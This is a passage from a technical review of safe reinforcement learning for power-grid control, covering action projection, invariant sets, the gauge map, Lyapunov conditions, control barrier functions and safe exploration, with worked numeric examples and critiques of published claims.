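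Dalal and colleagues also saw corrections become rarer during training in the spaceship corridor, where they used no such penalty. But a learner that rarely needs correction can still propose an unsafe action in an unfamiliar situation. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield active after training, whether or not they penalize the learner for blocked actions.

### Phasing the projection out

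Keeping the correction active is a problem when the solver is too slow. Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, trained a policy that uses projection at first and later works without it. In their simulations, attackers reduce the output of up to four generators, and the learner controls large batteries to keep voltages and line flows within their limits. It has five batteries on a 30-bus grid and four on a 57-bus grid.

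The trained policy takes 0.21 milliseconds per decision. An optimisation solver takes about 170 milliseconds, 817 times as long, and a controller that plans five steps ahead takes about 3 seconds. All three are fast enough for voltage control every three minutes. In an emergency, the solver would take most or all of the 100 to 300 milliseconds available.

During training, the grid receives a mixture of the policy's proposal and its projection:

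applied action = β × proposal + (1 − β) × projection.

The share β rises from 0 to 1 over the first 100,000 training steps, while adjustable penalties on violations train the policy to propose safe actions by itself. Once β reaches 1, the projection no longer has any effect.

The finished policy stayed within the limits in every test scenario on both grids. Its costs differed from those of an optimal power flow solver by an average of 5.2% on the 30-bus grid and 2.04% on the 57-bus grid. The paper gives the number of test scenarios as 5,000 in one place and 500 in another. If the scenarios are independent, no violations in 5,000 would put the true violation rate below about 0.06% with 95% confidence, compared with about 0.6% for 500.

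The paper also says that the method "ensures safety throughout the entire training process", but the formula does not support this. The projection is the safe action closest to the proposal. When the proposal is unsafe, a mixture with any β above zero is closer to it than the projection is, so the mixture must also be unsafe. On the small feeder, with a proposal of 0.8 and a projection of 0.5, a β of 0.1 gives an applied setting of 0.53 and a voltage of 1.053, while a β of 0.5 gives a setting of 0.65 and a voltage of 1.065.

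The mixture makes early violations smaller, which can give the policy time to learn. It prevents violations only if the policy's own proposals are already safe when β starts to rise. The published results do not include a count of violations during training. They also don't include a comparison with the same learner trained without projection, so the adjustable penalties alone might have produced an equally good policy.

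## Keeping a safe next action available

Engineers can ensure that a controller always has a safe action by keeping the system in states from which it can stay within its limits indefinitely. With a suitable model, this guarantee holds at every step of training, even for an untrained policy. It fails if the real system differs too much from the model. The set of permitted states may also be small, hard to calculate for a large network, and out of date once an operator switches a line.

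### When braking comes too late

Suppose a system has a position x, which must not exceed 10, and a speed w. At each step x increases by w, and the controller can then change w by at most 1. From x = 8 and w = 2, the next position is 10, which is within the limit whatever the controller does. But the controller can only reduce the speed to 1, so the following position is at least 11. From x = 7 at the same speed, the controller can brake in time, with the position rising to 9 and then 10 as the speed falls to 1 and then 0.

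A generator responds similarly. A battery can quickly change the generator's frequency, which corresponds to the speed, but the rotor angle changes only as a result of the frequency.

At a whole-number speed w, the system travels a further w + (w − 1) + … + 1 = w(w + 1)/2 before full braking stops it. It can therefore stay within the limit only if

x + w(w + 1)/2 ≤ 10.

An action is safe if the next state also leaves enough room to stop. At a speed of 2, the safe actions are:

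| Position | Safe changes in speed |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1 to +1 |
| 5 | −1 to 0 |
| 6 | −1 to −0.5 |
| 7 | −1 only |
| 8 | None |

A one-step check would allow every action in all five positions.

Disturbances increase the distance needed to stop. Suppose an outside force can add up to 0.5 to the speed at each step. In the worst case, full braking then removes only 0.5 per step, so stopping from a speed of 2 takes a distance of 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 5. The position must be 5 or less, instead of 7. If the force could add more than 1 per step, it could overpower the brakes, and no state would be safe.

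A *robust controlled-invariant set* is a set of states from which permitted controls can keep the system inside the set forever, under every disturbance in a stated range. If the whole set lies within the operating limits, a controller can keep the system within those limits by always choosing actions that keep the next state in the set. After each such action, another will be available at the next step.

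### Fitting a neural network's actions into the set

Tabas and Zhang used such a set for the restricted policy that stayed within its angle limit on the nine-bus network. Their model is linear:

next state = A × state + B × action + E × disturbance.

Before training, an optimisation program calculates a fallback controller and an invariant set, meaning a set of states that the grid never leaves if it starts there and the controller is running. The controller sets each device's power to a fixed weighted sum of the generators' angles and frequencies. The set is a polytope, a region with flat sides, and the program makes it as large as possible while meeting three conditions: the set lies within the operating limits, the fallback commands never exceed the devices' capacity, and no disturbance in the stated range can push the next state out of the set.

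The learner may take any action that keeps the next state in the set under every disturbance, even if the fallback controller would choose a different one. Because the model is linear and the set's sides are flat, the designer can calculate the worst disturbance for each side in advance. The safe actions in a given state are then the solutions to a list of linear inequalities.

A neural network can easily keep its outputs between −1 and 1, but the range of safe actions changes from state to state. Tabas and Zhang convert the network's range into the safe range with a formula called the *gauge map*. They treat the network's output as an offset from the fallback action, then keep its direction and change its length so that the edge of the network's range lands on the edge of the safe range.

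For example, suppose there is one battery, the fallback action is 0.3, and the safe offsets run from −0.2 to 0.6. An output of 0.5 is halfway to the upper edge, so it becomes an offset of 0.3. An output of −0.5 is halfway to the lower edge, so it becomes −0.1. The battery therefore receives a command of 0.6 or 0.2. For any number of devices, the formula is

offset = v × (largest entry of v, ignoring signs) / γ(v),

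where v is the network's output and γ(v) is the factor by which the safe region would have to be scaled to just reach v. In the example, γ is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for the positive output and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the negative one.

With several devices, the gauge map and projection can give different results. Suppose two batteries' offsets may total at most 0.6, and no other limit matters. The gauge map turns an output of (1, 0.5) into (0.4, 0.2), which keeps the two-to-one ratio. Projection chooses the closest safe pair, (0.55, 0.05).

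Unlike projection, the gauge map gives each output its own safe action, so the learner also explores the interior of the safe region. The map needs no solver during operation, and the training algorithm can calculate how a change in the network's weights alters the final action. Exploration noise has to be added before the map is applied, because noise added afterwards could push the action out of the safe region.

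In tests with random disturbances, the learned policy had lower costs than the fallback controller, with the same safety guarantee.

### What the guarantee assumes

Tabas and Zhang's proof covers every step of training, but it depends on these conditions:

- **Disturbances stay within the stated range.** Tabas and Zhang estimate the range from the capacity of the loads and renewable sources they don't control. It must also cover the errors of the linear model.
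- **The system starts inside the set.** The proof does not say how to return after a larger disturbance has pushed the system out.
- **The controller knows the full state, and the devices obey it.** It needs the angle and frequency of every generator. A delayed measurement or a slow battery can invalidate the calculation.
- **The network stays the same.** Tabas and Zhang leave changes in its layout to future work.

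A range based on ordinary changes in demand would not cover the sudden loss of a large power station. The designer can widen the range to include it, but this shrinks the set of safe states and may leave none. Su and colleagues warn that even methods designed for hard constraints can allow brief violations when the model doesn't match the real grid.

### Lyapunov conditions for frequency and voltage

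A *Lyapunov function* is an energy-like quantity that is lowest at equilibrium. If it falls steadily, the system returns to equilibrium. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, used one to derive a rule for inverters that help control frequency. Each inverter measures only the frequency at its own bus, and should absorb more power as that frequency rises, supply more as it falls, and do nothing at the nominal frequency.

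An inverter that follows this rule drains energy from the generators' swings. If ω is the frequency deviation, u(ω) is the power the inverter absorbs, and ω* is the deviation at which the grid will settle, the inverter changes the swing energy at the rate

−(ω − ω*) × (u(ω) − u(ω*)).

This rate is never positive if u always rises with ω. It isn't enough for u to have the same sign as ω, because a lasting shortage of power can make the grid settle below its nominal frequency.

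Cui and colleagues design the neural network so that its output increases with frequency for any set of weights, which means training can change the shape of the response but can't break this constraint. Their stability proof applies whenever the voltage angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees, regardless of the generators' inertia or the layout of the lines. It assumes lossless lines and constant voltage magnitudes. In their simulations, training without the constraint could produce unstable controllers.

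In voltage control, a controller can also cause instability by reacting too strongly. Suppose an inverter changes its reactive power at each step by k times the voltage error, and each added unit of reactive power raises the voltage by 0.1 per unit. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1k. With k = 15, an error of 0.04 becomes −0.02 and then 0.01. With k = 25, the same error becomes −0.06 and then 0.09. The error shrinks only if k is between 0 and 20.

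*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) applies limits of this kind to the slope of each neural network controller. The average cost with optimised limits was about 5% lower than with one uniform limit and about 18% lower than with the best linear controller. Unlike the frequency rule, these limits depend on how strongly reactive power affects the voltage, so they can change when operators reroute a feeder.

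For buses that can exchange measurements, *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) replaces the condition on each bus's controller with a less restrictive one on all the controllers together.

### Stable systems that exceed a limit

A stable system can exceed a limit before it settles. Suppose the energy of a generator's swing is angle² + speed², in suitable units, and the angle must not exceed 0.1. The generator is at an angle of 0.08 and moving outward at a speed of 0.08, so its energy is 0.0128. As it slows down, energy shifts from the speed term to the angle term. Even if damping removes a tenth of the energy before the generator turns back, the angle reaches √0.0115, or about 0.107, which exceeds the limit even though the energy fell the whole time.

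A Lyapunov function can enforce the limit if the energy starts low enough. In this example, no state with an energy of 0.01 or less has an angle above 0.1. These states form an invariant set as long as no new disturbance adds energy.

Most stability guarantees for learned frequency controllers do not ensure that a safe next action remains available. Cui and colleagues include the largest frequency deviation in the objective that training minimises, which penalises large deviations but sets no fixed limit on them. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (Yu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) also guarantees stability by design and uses learning to raise the lowest frequency after a disturbance.

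In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat stability and the frequency limit as separate requirements. Their controller briefly draws extra power from the spinning rotors of wind turbines to support a small grid with diesel generators. They calculate near-optimal responses that respect the frequency limit for many sampled disturbances, then train a neural network to imitate those responses. A Lyapunov condition in the training certifies that the network is stable on a simplified model. Nothing similar certifies the frequency limit, which the network learns only from the examples. The abstract says that the controller always keeps the frequency within its bounds, but the paper's list of contributions says only that it stays "close to" them in a test with several machines.

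### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* directly limits how quickly a system may approach a limit. It is different from the barrier term in a reward, which only encourages a learner to keep its distance. Here the controller has to obey the rule at every moment. If h is the distance to the limit, the rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −a × h,

where the designer chooses the constant a. Suppose the frequency may fall at most 0.07 hertz below nominal and a is 2 per second. When the frequency is 0.02 hertz low, it may fall by at most 0.10 hertz per second. When it is 0.06 hertz low, it may fall by at most 0.02 hertz per second, and at the limit it may not fall at all. Like a safety layer, a filter makes the smallest change to a command that satisfies the rule.

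*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) presents a filter of this kind for inverters that already respond to frequency. The ideal version would be impractical because it solves an optimisation problem using data from the whole network. The paper approximates it with a separate filter at each inverter, which uses only the local frequency and its rate of change.

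They tested the filters on a detailed simulation of a 39-bus network, with generators at five buses and controlled inverters at five others. Without the filters, a sudden load increase totalling 525 megawatts pushed the frequency at several inverter buses more than 0.07 hertz below nominal. With the filters on, the frequency stayed within that limit at all five inverter buses.

The filters failed in a test that limited the inverters' capacity. Two inverters reached their maximum output, and the frequency at one of their buses fell below its lower limit. Violations also occurred when the filters were too slow. There were none with filter time constants up to about 0.012 seconds, but they appeared and grew with slower filters, and they appeared at a shorter time constant in the detailed simulation than in the simplified model used for the design. The full proof of safety covers only the ideal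 filter with unlimited power.

Mo and Liu (2025), in *Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety*, include generator capacity in their controller design. The main controller returns the frequency to nominal at the lowest generation cost, and a barrier-function corrector adjusts its commands during the recovery. Using a linear model of each region of the grid, they prove that the controller and corrector together keep the frequency in its safe range and the generators within their capacity.

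Voltage is harder to protect than frequency because it can change almost at once when a load does, while the spinning mass of the generators keeps the frequency from jumping. Voltage follows from the power-flow equations, which many simplified models leave out. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) includes them, so that one filter can protect both voltage and frequency. The filter can be placed around any existing controller, which could include a learned policy.

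Their filter also has to account for commands that act through several stages, such as a generator's governor and turbine. The braking example has the same difficulty, since braking changes the speed first and the position only later. A rule based on position alone would act too late, so the condition has to include speed.

Albustami and colleagues also check the filtered system on a 39-bus network by calculating a region that contains every path the system could follow under a stated range of disturbances. Earlier checks of this kind covered networks of up to about 30 buses and did not include a filter. The analysis leaves out switching and the moments when equipment reaches its built-in limits, both of which are common in emergencies.

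*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) lists further open questions. Filters at different buses need compatible rules and enough power and energy to carry out their corrections, and there must be some assurance that their interaction with other devices won't make the grid unstable.

### Learning the model from inside the safe set

If no reliable model exists, a learner can start with a small set of safe actions and enlarge it as it collects data. Suppose the engineers of the small feeder know only that full solar output raises the voltage by between 0.05 and 0.20 per unit. To stay at or below 1.05 in the worst case, they must keep p at or below 0.25. At that setting they measure a rise of 0.025, accurate to within 0.005, so the rise at full output is between 0.08 and 0.12. Settings up to 0.41 are therefore safe. A measurement of the same accuracy at 0.41 extends the safe range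 to about 0.44. The voltage never exceeds its limit, even though the engineers didn't know the line's resistance when they began.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, apply this idea to whole policies. Their algorithm, ActSafe, needs at least one policy that is already known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or expert demonstrations. It then repeats these steps:

1. Find the range of models that fit the data so far.
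2. Keep only the policies whose expected cost stays within the budget under every one of those models. This is the pessimistic safe set.
3. Run the policy in this set whose results are the most uncertain, and add the new data.

As the range of models narrows, more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm starts choosing policies for their reward instead. It explores first because a learner that pursued only reward might never collect the data needed to show that a better policy is safe.

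In the theoretical version, As and colleagues use a Gaussian process as the model. This is a statistical method that fits a smooth function to data and gives a wider range of predictions where data are scarce. They prove that, with a chosen probability, every episode's policy keeps its expected total cost within the budget. This is weaker than the guarantee from an invariant set because it limits only an average. The proof also assumes that the system's behaviour is smooth to a known degree, and a relay that suddenly disconnects equipment would violate that assumption.

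As and colleagues tested this version on two simulated tasks, a swinging pendulum and a cart balancing a pole. ActSafe did not break the limits in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used the average prediction and ignored its uncertainty broke them, as did an exploration method with no safety rule. ActSafe's caution also lowered its final reward.

For robots that navigate by camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and treated disagreement between them as uncertainty. Untrained networks cannot give useful warnings, so every learner first had 200,000 steps in which violations did not count. After that, ActSafe broke the limits much less than the other methods. In three harder tasks, where the robot earned a reward only for reaching its goal, ActSafe exceeded the limit once.

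The warm-up period makes these results less relevant to a live grid. On a feeder with three-minute steps, 200,000 steps would take about 14 months, so the warm-up would probably have to run in a simulator.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) calculates the invariant set from data. Its method accepts an action only if a cautious estimate puts the probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps at or above a chosen level, such as 99%. Like Tabas and Zhang's method, it produces a set of safe actions for each state, but it allows a small risk and covers a limited time horizon.

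Su and colleagues found few uses of Gaussian processes for safe learning in power systems. The method requires heavy computation when there are many variables, and its results are sensitive to the designer's assumptions about smoothness.

### Caution, network size and switching

An invariant set has to allow for the worst sequence of disturbances, however unlikely. Tabas and Zhang's simulated loads drift gradually, but their set also allows for loads that jump between extremes at every step. The policy therefore avoids some states that would almost always be safe. Their method excludes more states because it considers only linear fallback controllers and sets with flat sides. A more flexible controller might keep a larger set safe.

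The set is much harder to calculate for larger networks. The nine-bus model has three generators and six state variables, an angle and a frequency for each generator. A network with 54 generators would have 108 state variables. A matrix that relates every variable to every other would grow from 36 entries to 11,664, and the difficulty of the optimisation usually grows faster than the matrix. More general methods that divide the state space into a grid only work for very small systems, because even six variables with 50 values each produce about 16 billion combinations.

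The gauge map still takes little computation because it only evaluates a list of inequalities. Finding the set takes most of the computation. Lyapunov methods can also be difficult to extend, according to Su and colleagues, because someone has to find a suitable function, and it may not handle many different limits at once. Jin lists large networks and uncertainty among the remaining challenges for safe reinforcement learning on grids.

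Switching a line changes the model, so the old set may no longer be safe. Suppose the brakes in the first example weaken and can change the speed by only 0.5 per step. The stopping distance from a speed of 2 grows from 3 to 5. A system at position 7 was safe before the change but now cannot avoid exceeding the limit, so calculating a new set after the change would be too late.

Operators could prepare for this by calculating a set for each likely outage and keeping the grid in states that belong to all of them. This would extend the N−1 rule from steady conditions to the seconds after a fault. A grid with 59 lines would need 60 sets to cover normal operation and every single outage, and another 1,711 to cover every pair. The states common to all the sets might also be too few to run the grid economically.

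Local rules depend less on the network's layout. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's filters measure how the frequency is changing, so they don't need a network model during operation. The safe range for their settings still depends on the network and the generators' inertia. Cui and colleagues' stability rule doesn't have to be recalculated after a line is switched, provided the grid still has a suitable equilibrium. However, it doesn't guarantee that the frequency will stay within its limits while the grid settles.
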